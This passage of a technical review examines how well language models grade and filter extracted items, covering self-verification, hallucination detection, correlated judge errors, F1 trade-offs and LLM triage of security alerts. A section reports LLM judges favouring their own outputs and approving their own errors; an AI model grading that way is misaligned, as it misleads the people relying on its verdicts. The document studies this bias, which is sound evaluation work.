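Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a verifier in a different family. Models that solved the problems better gained no more from self-checking than weaker ones, and they had a higher false-accept rate on their own answers. Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models have already checked an answer before giving it. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If they are right,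 the remaining errors have already passed the model's own checks once, and a second pass by a current reasoning model will add less than results from older models suggest.

The gains also depended on the task, which partly answers the sceptics' question. They were larger for problems such as Sudoku, where checking a solution takes far less work than finding it, and smaller for questions of fact, where a model can check an answer only if it already knows it. Checking an item extracted from a document is probably closer to the Sudoku case, because the evidence is in the prompt, while checking an item listed from memory is a question of fact.

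### Grading from memory

*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) tested this second case. The study started from 26,803 sentences that state known facts, covering 41 types of relation. The model paraphrased each sentence, then made the paraphrase false by changing one key phrase, such as "Scotland" to "Ireland" in a sentence about a musician's origins. It then judged whether each sentence was true or false, without any reference text. One prompt asked for a plain yes or no, and another asked the model to reason step by step first.

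Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of false sentences that GPT-3.5 Turbo detected from 21.9% to 58.2%. The share rose from 23.3% to 58.4% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 52.4% to 68.5% for Llama 3.1 70B. Breaking the sentence into parts seems to make the model retrieve information about each part before it judges the sentence.

The slight loss of precision that Kadotani and colleagues describe, from 85.1% to 83.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, understates the harm that reasoning does to a filter. The test had equal numbers of true and false sentences, so the published figures imply that reasoning raised the share of true sentences wrongly flagged from about 4% to about 11%. In the terms used here, f fell from 0.78 to 0.42, while t fell from about 0.96 to 0.89. The plain yes-or-no prompt could be the better choice for a list that contains few errors.

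Detection also depended on how well known the fact was. The researchers measured popularity by the Wikipedia page views of a sentence's subject and object. Across 20 groups of sentences, popularity and the share of errors caught had a rank correlation of 0.574. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more than 80% of false sentences about geography and companies, but under 40% of those about people and entertainment. Self-grading from memory is therefore weakest on obscure items, where a model is probably also most likely to invent something.

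Real hallucinations may be harder to catch than these planted errors, because the model wrote the false sentences on request, often by altering correct ones that it may well have known were correct. To test whether the errors were realistic, the researchers hid the altered phrase and had the model fill the gap. It reproduced the planted error 3.17% of the time, compared with 0.775% by chance. This leaves open how closely most of the planted errors resemble natural ones.

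Training can improve self-grading. VeriFY, a method from Altinisik and colleagues, teaches a model to answer, question itself, answer again and decline if the two answers conflict. The training examples must include wrong answers, and a model trained on them in the usual way would learn the false facts too. VeriFY therefore leaves the wrong answers visible but excludes them from the training objective, so the model learns to react to errors without learning to repeat them.

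The researchers compared VeriFY with two alternatives. *Knowledge probing* trains a model to decline questions it previously got wrong. *Self-consistency* needs no training. The model answers each question several times and declines if the answers disagree. The table gives results on trivia questions for two of the eight models, as percentages of all questions. "Answered" is coverage, the share of questions the model attempted.

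| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 77.0 | 22.0 | 99.0 |
| | Knowledge probing | 64.3 | 6.9 | 71.2 |
| | Self-consistency | 74.0 | 11.3 | 85.3 |
| | VeriFY | 74.3 | 9.7 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 55.5 | 40.5 | 96.0 |
| | Knowledge probing | 33.5 | 5.7 | 39.2 |
| | Self-consistency | 14.8 | 1.7 | 16.5 |
| | VeriFY | 50.0 | 13.7 | 63.7 |

On the larger model, VeriFY was only slightly better than self-consistency. On the smaller one, self-consistency removed nearly all the wrong answers but also almost three quarters of the correct ones, apparently because the model could not reliably detect whether its samples agreed. VeriFY gave 90% as many correct answers as the original model, but it also let through more errors than either alternative. It is therefore the better choice for recall, but might not suit a user who needs very few errors.

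The skill weakened on unfamiliar material. Gemma-2-9B declined to answer about 6% of the trivia questions it could have answered correctly, and about 19% of such questions on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts.

VeriFY training also failed to carry over between model families. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on examples generated by Qwen2.5-7B, it declined only 1.5% of questions and was hardly more accurate than before. Examples from the smaller Gemma-2-2B worked much better. VeriFY seems partly to teach a model the limits of its own family's knowledge. Checking a chain of reasoning is apparently a more general skill. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained to check their own solutions also became good at checking those of other models.

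### Grading with the source in the prompt

Giving the grader the source text supplies knowledge it might lack. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored the answers of a chatbot that helps students with policy questions. The grader received the same retrieved text as the chatbot and gave each answer 0 to 2 points for groundedness (whether the text supports it) and for correctness. Its agreement with human raters, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.400 for groundedness and 0.144 for correctness. GPT-5.4 also scored correctness higher than people did, by 0.202 points on average, compared with 0.035 for groundedness. The source text helped, but a kappa of 0.400 still leaves a good deal of disagreement.

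One likely reason is that graders stop checking too early. *When Verification Fails* (2026) describes models that test a scientific claim's most prominent condition against the evidence, then accept the claim even if another condition fails. The paper attributes this to training tasks that reward finding some supporting evidence, whereas a claim is supported only if every part of it is. Better prompts changed this behaviour but did not eliminate it. A grader could make the same mistake with the olanzapine relation from the previous section.

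Small models can make their answers worse when they check them, even with the source available. *Self-Refine Fails for Grounded RAG at Small Scale* (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer questions using retrieved passages, then criticise and rewrite its answers. When most of the passages were relevant, this lowered the share of citations that supported their sentences by 9.37 percentage points. When many were irrelevant, a related score rose by 2.37 points. A crude rule that triggered a rewrite when a low share of the answer's content words appeared in the passages did better in both settings. Like Huang and colleagues' experiments, this one tested rewriting, so part of the damage may have come from the new text rather than from the model misjudging its original answer.

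A larger medical study, *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), separated detection from the final decision. Ren evaluated an assistant that answers clinical questions offline, on a phone or tablet, for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. To find out how closely the underlying models kept to their sources, Ren gave each one the relevant guideline passages for 2,989 questions and checked the answers in two stages.

1. Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations, passed or failed every answer. Only 36% to 57% of its failures were real hallucinations, depending on the model and prompt under test.
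2. GPT-5 reread each failed answer and sorted it into one of five groups: contradiction, unsupported addition, omission, refusal or unclear. Only the first two counted as hallucinations.

When GPT-5 rechecked the answers from Gemma 4 with a basic prompt that Lynx had failed, it confirmed 79 as hallucinated and cleared 63 omissions and 27 refusals. An extraction filter could protect recall in the same way, by sending the items its detector rejects to a second grader and dropping only those that both reject. Suppose the detector keeps 80% of true items and the second grader rescues 90% of the rest. If their mistakes are independent, the filter keeps 98% of true items. The second stage also raises the false-accept rate, because it can wrongly clear hallucinations that the detector caught and never sees the ones it missed.

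It is unclear how many hallucinated answers Lynx missed. Ren had GPT-5 reread a sample of 50 answers that Lynx had passed for each combination of model and prompt, then extrapolated. That raised the estimated hallucination rate for Gemma 4 with the basic prompt from 2.64% to 19.1%, and for one setting of the much larger Qwen3.5 from 0.97% to 96.0%. Ren sets these estimates aside as an effect of length, because long answers contain sound medical advice that is not in the three passages supplied. But such advice still meets the study's definition of an unsupported addition, which is a clinical claim that the passages do not support, and an extraction task would apply the same test. If the 19.1% is right, Lynx found only about one in seven of Gemma 4's hallucinated answers. Samples of 50 are too small to settle the matter, but they give reason to doubt that Lynx caught nearly everything.

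Ren also found that graders differ widely in strictness. In a separate test, five models judged whether medical answers met physician-written criteria, and Ren compared 6,853 of their verdicts with those of physicians. GPT-5 agreed with 70% of the physicians' approvals and 82% of their rejections, while Llama 4 Maverick agreed with 96% of the approvals and 45% of the rejections. A grader's good record on one task is weak evidence that it will do well on another. The best balanced of the five was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, but it failed Ren's validation for hallucination detection because it labelled omissions and refusals as hallucinations.

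Results can vary much more where support is hard to define. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental-health chatbots, GPT models caught only 9.3% of hallucinations. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 caught every omission, but 18.6% of the omissions it reported were real.

### Does a model favour its own items?

Self-preference is a tendency to judge one's own output more favourably than equally good output from elsewhere. It is hard to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) controls for this by comparing a judge's scores with reference judgments of the same answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses human labels and also subtracts the preference that unrelated judges show for the same model. The bias remained for most of the pairs it tested.

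*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) is the closest match to item-by-item grading. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria that a program could also check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a given test. Pombal et al. divided each model's false-accept rate on its own output by its average rate on output from models in unrelated families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

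On tests of code, the ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of the twelve judges. It was about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. On the simpler instructions, eleven judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its high ratio is probably due in part to how few errors it accepted from other models.

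Some of this self-preference may be repeated misunderstanding rather than favouritism. A model that misunderstands a specification when it writes a program will probably misunderstand it again when it predicts whether the program passes. Pombal and colleagues controlled for the general difficulty of each case, but that would not remove the effect of a weakness specific to one model. The cause matters little for a filter, since the grader approves the error either way. Judging one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than judging them all together, which is a disadvantage of the usual item-by-item design.

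Newer models also favour their own answers, although the size of the bias depends on the measure. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. The judges were not told which model had written which answer. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. Across the eight models, this gap ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

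Naming the models reduced the effect slightly, by 0.09 positions, so name recognition alone doesn't explain it. The effect seems to come from style, or from criteria for a good answer that the judge and writer share. This weakens one argument for self-grading. A fresh prompt removes the draft's context, but the item still reflects the generator's habits of wording and selection.

The ranking result probably overstates the problem for a filter, because a keep-or-drop verdict is closer to a score than to a ranking. When the judges scored each answer from 0 to 5, they did not consistently favour their own. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other judges did, Claude Opus 5 showed almost no difference, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower. The items in a filter are also short, which leaves less room for style. Physician review of the answers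 is still incomplete, so the study compares judges with one another and not with clinical experts.

### Errors that other models share

Using a grader from another company helps, as the experiments by Lu and colleagues showed, but different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions and found that they often chose the same wrong option, and did so more often when both were accurate overall. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

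In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

These were tests of memory, so gaps in public training data could explain much of the overlap. Supplying the source should remove that cause, but it leaves others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models built for grading and found that both kinds made errors in the same places. Possible causes include overly literal reading and conventions that the human raters followed but nobody wrote into the prompt. In the second case, the error is partly a fault in the instructions, and a different grader will not fix it.

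Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured what the overlap does to a panel of judges. Each judge chose the better of two responses, and the researchers calculated how strongly the judges' errors correlated. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Their main panel consisted of five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download), each with two different prompts. The average correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges were worth 10 / 2.85, or about 3.5.

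Stronger judges were less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together were about as informative as 1.4 independent judges. With that correlation and an error rate of 8%, when one judge is wrong, any other is also wrong about 60% of the time. Judges from different companies shared errors about as often as judges from the same company. Ren chose models from different families so that the audit would not make the same errors as the systems under test, but given these figures, that choice probably protected the audit only partly.

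Partial independence can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had several models vote on candidate solutions to reasoning problems, and the vote beat a single model's verdicts on all seven benchmarks. The advantage held when the panel consisted of strong models, including Claude Opus 4.8. This does not conflict with the Colombian result, because the comparison there was with the best of 15 models, which a user can identify only with labelled data.

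Hossain and colleagues got the most independent judgements by mixing strong and weak judges. Errors by the leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of the small open-weight models, and a mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But on the same test, the panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. The small judges were right only about two thirds of the time, so a filter that let any one of them reject an item would remove many true items.

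## How much recall does filtering cost?

The share of recall that a filter costs depends only on its true-accept rate, t. Precision depends on the false-accept rate, f, as well. If the generator's list has precision P and recall R, then

- precision after filtering = Pt / (Pt + (1 − P)f)
- recall after filtering = Rt

A grader that drops a tenth of the true items costs a tenth of the recall, however many errors it catches.

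Precision is easier to follow as odds, the number of true items per hallucinated one. If P′ is the precision after filtering, then

P′ / (1 − P′) = P / (1 − P) × t / f.

Precision therefore depends on the ratio of t to f, not on the size of either. From the earlier list of 60 true and 20 hallucinated items, a grader with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 keeps 54 true and 6 hallucinated, while one with t = 0.3 and f = 0.1 keeps 18 and 2. Precision is 0.90 in both cases, but recall is 0.54 in the first and 0.18 in the second. A reader can also use the odds formula to calculate t from f and the precision before and after filtering, even if a paper doesn't report the final recall.

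### When a filter raises F1

Let a be the number of true items in the generator's list, n the length of that list and G the number of items on the gold list. Since P = a/n and R = a/G, the formula for F1 simplifies to 2a / (n + G). If a filter removes a batch of k items, m of them true, F1 becomes 2(a − m) / (n − k + G). This is an improvement if

(a − m)(n + G) > a(n + G − k).

Subtracting a(n + G) from both sides and rearranging gives

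m / k < a / (n + G) = F1 / 2.

Removing a batch of items raises F1 only if the share of true items in the batch is below half the current F1. In the 100-item document, F1 starts at 0.667, so removing a first batch raises F1 only if less than one third of its items are true.

| Filter | True items left | Hallucinated items left | Precision | Recall | F1 | True share of removed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
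| None | 60 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.667 | – |
| t = 0.90, f = 0.3 | 54 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.675 | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| t = 0.85, f = 0.3 | 51 | 6 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.650 | 9 of 23 (39%) |

Losing three more true items is enough to turn a small gain into a loss. The rule also explains the reversal in Sun's experiment. According to one gold list, 14% of the deleted relations were true, which was below that list's limit, so the deletions raised F1. According to the other, 31% were true, which was above its limit, so the deletions lowered F1.

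For a whole filter, the same inequality has a convenient form. Let H be the number of hallucinated items in the generator's list. The filter removes a(1 − t) true items and H(1 − f) hallucinated ones, and substituting these into the inequality gives

(1 − t) / (1 − f) < H / (G + H).

With 20 hallucinated items and a gold list of 100, the right-hand side is 1/6. At f = 0.3, the grader needs a t above 0.883 to raise F1. Even a grader that caught every hallucinated item would lower F1 if its t were below 0.833. If the generator had returned only 5 hallucinated items with its 60 true ones, a grader with f = 0.3 would need a t above 0.967. The same filter can therefore raise F1 for one generator and lower it for another that hallucinates less.

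Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the matching result for scores. Suppose each item has a calibrated probability of being true, so that 30% of the items scored 0.3 are true. F1 is then highest when the filter keeps every item whose probability is at least half of the maximum achievable F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the cut-off is never above 0.5. A grader that drops every item more likely to be false than true is therefore usually too strict to maximize F1.

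The rule has two odd consequences. First, whether to keep an item depends on the rest of the list. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a probability of 0.1 is worth keeping if it is the best one available. The same item should be dropped from a long list where every other item has a probability of 0.5, because the best F1 is then close to 2/3 and the cut-off is about 1/3. Second, if the scores carry no information, the best policy is to keep everything, which Lipton and colleagues also proved. This also follows from the inequality above, because when a grader has t = f, the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is always smaller.

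F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which is exactly right for few real tasks. Users who care more about recall often use F2, which equals 5a / (n + 4G). By the same algebra, removing a batch raises F2 only if the batch's true share is below F2/5. In the 100-item document that limit is 12.5%, so the filter with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 raises F1 but lowers F2 from 0.625 to 0.587.

### High precision from very few relations

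*Reasoning vs. Critic-Based Verification for Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (Assi, Karabadji and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter on 75 abstracts from BioRED, a benchmark of relations between genes, diseases and chemicals. The generator received each abstract with a list of its entities and returned triples. A second prompt, the critic, then had the model check whether the text explicitly supported each triple, considering negation, speculation and the direction of the relation. The filter kept only the triples the critic labelled correct.

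With the small model Llama-3.2, filtering cut false positives from 1,089 to 452 and raised precision from 0.050 to 0.079. Recall fell from 0.090 to 0.062, so the filter removed almost a third of the true relations the model had found. F1 still rose slightly, from 0.064 to 0.070, because only about 3% of the removed relations were true, just below the 3.2% limit for improving F1 on a list this poor.

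In Assi and colleagues' study, the critic raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's precision from 33.1% to 74.1%. They do not give the recall after this step, but their other figures imply it. The critic removed 92.6% of the 95 false positives, leaving 7. Given the precision before and after, the number of true relations would have fallen from about 47 to about 20. That would cut recall from 7.4% to about 3% and halve F1.

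The table applies the same calculation to the other models. All the counts of true relations are inferred, as are the final F1 scores for every model except Llama-3.2.

| Generator and critic | True relations | False positives | t | f | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, no example in prompt | 57 → 39 | 1,089 → 452 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.064 → 0.070 |
| Llama-3.2, one example | 59 → 52 | 395 → 234 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.109 → 0.114 |
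| Gemini 3 Pro | 164 → 156 | 264 → 235 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.31 → 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 52 → 35 | 68 → 37 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.14 → 0.10 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, extended thinking | 39 → 22 | 31 → 11 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.11 → 0.07 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 47 → 20 | 95 → 7 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.12 → 0.06 |

By these figures, the critic raised F1 only for Llama-3.2. Assi and colleagues describe its precision of 74.1% as competitive with supervised models, but those models reach an F1 of roughly 0.63 to 0.70 on the benchmark. Only 27 relations remained after filtering, so the 95% confidence interval for that precision is about 55% to 87%.

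These numbers need some caution because the published tables are inconsistent. The caption of the model comparison says the critic was switched on, but the precision figures for Claude and Gemini match those listed in another table for output before the critic. For Llama-3.2, that other table has precision rising from 0.182 to 0.307, whereas the main results give 0.182 as the precision after the critic. A rise to 0.307 with 40.8% fewer false positives would also require t = 1.18, which is impossible because a filter can't add correct relations. Gemini's F1 score is also 0.307, so the figure may be a copying error. The Claude reconstruction looks sounder. Counts of 47 correct and 95 false relations before the critic, and 20 and 7 after it, reproduce the published precision figures and the 92.6% reduction exactly. They also imply a gold list of about 635 relations, which agrees with the figure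 from the Llama results.

A better generator prompt reduced false positives more than the critic did, without lowering recall. Adding one worked example cut Llama-3.2's false positives from 1,089 to 395, while recall went from 0.090 to 0.094. The example showed how to copy entity names and which relation labels BioRED allows. Many of the original errors appear to have been sound relations with the wrong label, such as "results in" instead of "positive correlation". A critic that only checks relations against the text would not catch these errors, which probably explains part of its high false-accept rate.

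### Citations that a program can look up

Piccioli and colleagues' legal citation check lost far fewer true items. Two tax law experts checked 264 citations that the model had extracted from 50 judgments and found 31 hallucinated ones. The filter removed 29 of those and 7 of the 233 valid citations, so t = 0.97 and f = 0.06. The share of hallucinated citations fell from 11.7% to 0.9%. With only 50 judgments, the 95% confidence interval for the loss of valid citations runs from 1.1% to 5.3%.

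Only 19% of the removed citations were valid. The system's F1 after filtering was between 0.72 and 0.77, measured against the experts' own lists, so 19% is well below the limit for a useful deletion. The generator caused much more of the missing recall than the filter did. It found only 70% of the legal issues on one expert's list and 82% of those on the other's, partly because its prompt asked for only the main one or two issues per judgment.

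The two hallucinations that survived the filter were both court rulings. The filter accepts a citation if its number appears in the judgment with its year within 100 characters, and both invented rulings matched a number and year that belonged to something else. This loose rule occasionally lets an error through, but it also keeps valid citations that are abbreviated or worded differently, which a stricter rule would drop.

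### A scoring rule that rewards empty answers

Filtering seems to reduce recall very little in *Noise or Nuance* (Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2025). The task came from a competition in which Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, had to complete triples from memory, for example by naming the countries that border Greece. *Noise or Nuance* compares several filters on the same answers to 100 questions, before any regeneration.

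| Filter | How it decides | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.101 | 0.310 | 0.152 |
| Judge | Model scores the triple from 0 to 100 three times; keep if the average is at least 50 | 0.438 | 0.305 | 0.360 |
| Judge, varied randomness | Same, with a different sampling setting each time | 0.286 | 0.295 | 0.290 |
| Translation | Model rewrites the triple as a sentence, then checks that the meanings match | 0.340 | 0.290 | 0.313 |
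| Consensus | Keep answers that appear at least twice | 0.147 | 0.341 | 0.205 |

The judge more than quadrupled precision and appeared to lose almost no recall. The consensus method raised recall, which filtering alone cannot do. Clay and colleagues suspect that the model introduced new answers when it merged the old ones.

The competition's scoring script makes the precision figures hard to interpret. It scores each question separately and averages the results, and it gives a question a precision of 1 if the system returns no answer. When a filter deletes a question's only answer and that answer is wrong, the question's precision therefore rises from 0 to 1. *Judge, Generator, Executioner* (2025), a companion paper by the same researchers, reports that an empty file scored 1.0 for precision and 0.203 for both recall and F1. The recall presumably came from questions whose correct answer is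 an empty list, such as the place of death of a living person.

Recall has the opposite problem, because it can hardly fall below the score of an empty file. The judge lowered recall by 0.005, and could have lowered it by at most 0.107 if that floor was also about 0.2 in the 100-question sample. The true loss may well have been small, but we can't calculate t or f from averages over questions, because they don't show how many correct and incorrect answers the judge removed.

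The effect is plainer in the competition results in *LM-KBC 2025* (Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues, 2025). The complete system from Clay and colleagues, with both consensus and a judge, had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.00 on the capacities of stadiums and similar venues. Each of these questions has an answer, so zero recall means the system got none of them right. The precision of 0.82 can only have come from questions the script treated as unanswered. On countries' land borders, the system's recall was 0.149, compared with 0.8125 for the organisers' simple baseline.

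The consensus step also removed many numerical answers, and bad formatting may have made the script treat some answers as empty. Clay and colleagues still think the judge was probably too harsh, since an earlier version accepted as few as a fifth of the candidates. The judge also accepted some answers by mistake. When the candidate answer was a number, the judge sometimes returned that number instead of a score, and the system accepted the answer because the number was above 50.

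### Real bugs among the dismissed alerts

Some of the clearest measurements of lost recall come from software security, where missed bugs are serious enough that researchers count them. Static-analysis tools search source code for possible bugs without running it, and they raise many false alarms. Developers now use LLMs to grade these alerts. Here a conventional program generates the items, and false alarms take the place of hallucinated items, but recall is calculated the same way.

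*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of which contain a planted vulnerability. Together, four scanners flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 safe programs. The most effective grader was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, running in SWE-agent, a framework that lets a model open files and run commands. It reduced the share of safe programs with an alert from 98.3% to 6.3%, so f was about 0.06. It dismissed real vulnerabilities in 314 of its 1,411 completed runs on the vulnerable programs, so t was 0.78.

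Whether this filter helps depends on the measure. If the scanners had flagged all 1,411 vulnerable programs, the filter would have raised F1 from 0.68 to 0.85 but lowered F2 from 0.84 to 0.80. Xiong and Zhang conclude that such agents should advise developers rather than suppress alerts automatically.

They also tested 50 alerts from real Java projects, 19 of them genuine. The next table shows the results for three models given the same instructions in OpenHands, another agent framework. GPT-5's results are missing two runs.

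| Model | Genuine alerts kept | t | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 19 of 19 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 of 19 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 6 of 18 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

In this test, GPT-5 identified 93.3% of false alarms, the study's highest rate on real Java code, but it also dismissed two thirds of the genuine alerts. Although the samples are small and one person labelled most of the alerts, the differences between the models are too large to be just noise.

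*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to filter 433 bug alerts from the advertising software of Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Human reviewers had already found that 105 were real bugs and 328 were false alarms. The best method overall combined program analysis with a language model. With Claude Opus 4, it kept 88% of the real bugs (t = 0.88) and 6% of the false alarms (f = 0.06), so it removed about 308 false alarms and 13 real bugs. Tencent's developers spend 10 to 20 minutes checking each alert, so the filter would save them roughly 50 to 100 hours, or 4 to 8 hours per missed bug. That could be a good trade if the missed bugs are minor, but a terrible one if they are serious.

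A test needs many true items to show that a filter keeps enough of them. In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) tested an AI agent that attacks deliberately vulnerable systems and reports the weaknesses it finds. The full system, including a model that verified each finding, had to meet a limit set in advance: keeping at least 90% of the true findings, with statistical confidence. It kept 93.8% but failed because the lower confidence bound was 87.5%. By a standard approximation, a test with an observed rate of 93.8% needs at least about 110 independent true items to rule out a true rate below 90%. Another model decided which findings were true, which adds uncertainty.

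Testing only the findings that survive filtering cannot measure the loss of recall. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes a system that looks for vulnerabilities, then simulates an attacker to see whether each one is exploitable. This second pass reduced 376 findings to 190. Automated tests then produced working exploits for 144 of the 190, which is good evidence of precision. The loss of recall depends on how many of the 186 rejected findings were real. If 10% were real, t would be at most about 0.91, and if 30% were real, at most about 0.77, even if all 190 surviving findings were real. Checking a random sample of the rejected findings would give a better estimate of t without a gold list, because t concerns only the true items that the generator found.

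### Why the cost differs so much

The table collects the cases for which t and f are recoverable, from the smallest loss of true items to the largest.

| Study | Grader | True items dropped | t | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccioli and colleagues | Search for the citation in the text | 7 of 233 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Assi and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | about 8 of 164 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Du and colleagues | Claude Opus 4 with program analysis | about 13 of 105 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
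| Du and colleagues | Claude Opus 4, basic prompt | about 18 of 105 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Xiong and Zhang | Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent | 314 of 1,411 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Assi and colleagues | Llama-3.2, no example | about 18 of 57 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Assi and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | about 27 of 47 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

Four of these graders let through only 6% or 7% of the errors, but the share of true items they kept ranged from 43% to 97%. A grader can therefore have a low false-accept rate without rejecting many true items. The differences seem to come mainly from the type of error, the evidence available and the strictness of the grader.

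**Type of error.** Four types of flaw account for roughly 290 of the 314 vulnerabilities that Claude Sonnet 4 dismissed, though they made up only about 27% of the vulnerable programs. It missed 77% of the cases of weak cryptography, 84.5% of weak hashing, 77% of trust boundary violations (code that mixes trusted and untrusted data) and half of the insecure cookies. On everything else, t was about 0.98. It missed 1.1% of the SQL injection flaws and 0.4% of the cross-site scripting flaws, where an attacker's input reaches a dangerous operation and the grader can trace its path through the code.

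Recognising a weak algorithm requires knowledge of security standards and often of the program's configuration. The agent tended to dismiss such alerts as advice on best practice, or to assume protections that did not exist. It also kept false alarms about cryptography because the programs displayed internal error messages to the user, and it treated that unrelated flaw as confirmation of the alert. An average t can hide a category in which the filter is nearly useless, and a user who needs those items should exempt them from filtering.

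The legal study has a similar weakness. General principles of law made up 29 of the 264 extracted citations but 20 of the 31 hallucinations. In 12 of those 20 cases, the phrase appeared in the judgment but was not a recognised legal principle, so a text search would not have removed it. Piccioli and colleagues had their experts compile a list of 182 accepted principles, and the filter keeps a principle only if it is on the list and in the judgment. This works because the set of principles is small and fairly stable, but most relations between genes and diseases have no such list.

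A program can check most citations by looking them up, but the facts needed to confirm or rule out a software bug may be spread over many functions. Du and colleagues gave the same model, Claude Opus 4, increasingly specific help.

| Help for the grader | t | f |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Descriptions of the bug types | 0.87 | 0.40 |
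| Examples of real bugs and false alarms | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Surrounding code (LLM4SA) | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Conditions on the path to the bug (LLM4PFA) | 0.88 | 0.06 |

The basic prompt barely helped, raising F1 on the 433 alerts from 0.39 with no filter to 0.40. Adding examples and surrounding code removed many more false alarms, but also more real bugs. In the last row, program analysis first extracts the conditions that must all hold for the program to reach the bug, and the model then works out whether they can hold together. This method had the lowest f of the six and still kept more real bugs than the basic prompt.

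A model can filter out more false alarms as an agent than when it is given the same files in a single prompt. Xiong and Zhang ran another test on 50 alerts in C and C++ code that was newer than the model's training data. Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent let through 1 of 22 false alarms. When the researchers pasted the files that the agent had opened into a single prompt, the model let through 14. It kept 27 of 28 genuine alerts either way. The agent did better because it checked one thing at a time, for example by searching for later uses of a variable that seemed to have none.

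Assi and colleagues' critic rejected speculative relations, as it was prompted to, but it also rejected others because the grammar was complicated. In a sentence like "The drug, an inhibitor of Protein X, showed...", it sometimes failed to connect the drug with the verb and labelled the relation unsupported. When a critic is told to demand explicit support, any misreading of this kind makes it discard a valid item.

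How strictly a prompt filters depends on the model. With the same critic prompt, Gemini 3 Pro kept about 95% of the true relations and Claude 4.5 Sonnet kept about 43%, although each model was checking its own output. The three models in OpenHands checked the same alerts and differed even more. Anyone who changes a filter's model should therefore measure t again, even if the prompt stays the same.

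How a program handles checks that end without a verdict can matter as much as the wording of the prompt. NVIDIA's library treats them as rejections. In one version of the C and C++ test, Xiong and Zhang prevented the agent from opening other files. It then kept 12 of the 28 genuine alerts and dismissed none, which leaves 16 undecided. The value of t would be 0.43 if a program dropped the undecided alerts and 1 if it kept them. The security tool described in *QASecClaw* (2026) keeps the entire batch of alerts, including any false alarms, if a call to the model fails, times out or returns malformed JSON.

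## Where should the cut-off for dropping an item be set?

A grader that only outputs "keep" or "drop" has one true-accept rate and one false-accept rate. If it returns a score instead, both rates depend on the cut-off, so the user can trade recall against precision by moving the cut-off, without changing the model or the prompt. The score may be a stated confidence, an entailment score or the share of samples that agree.

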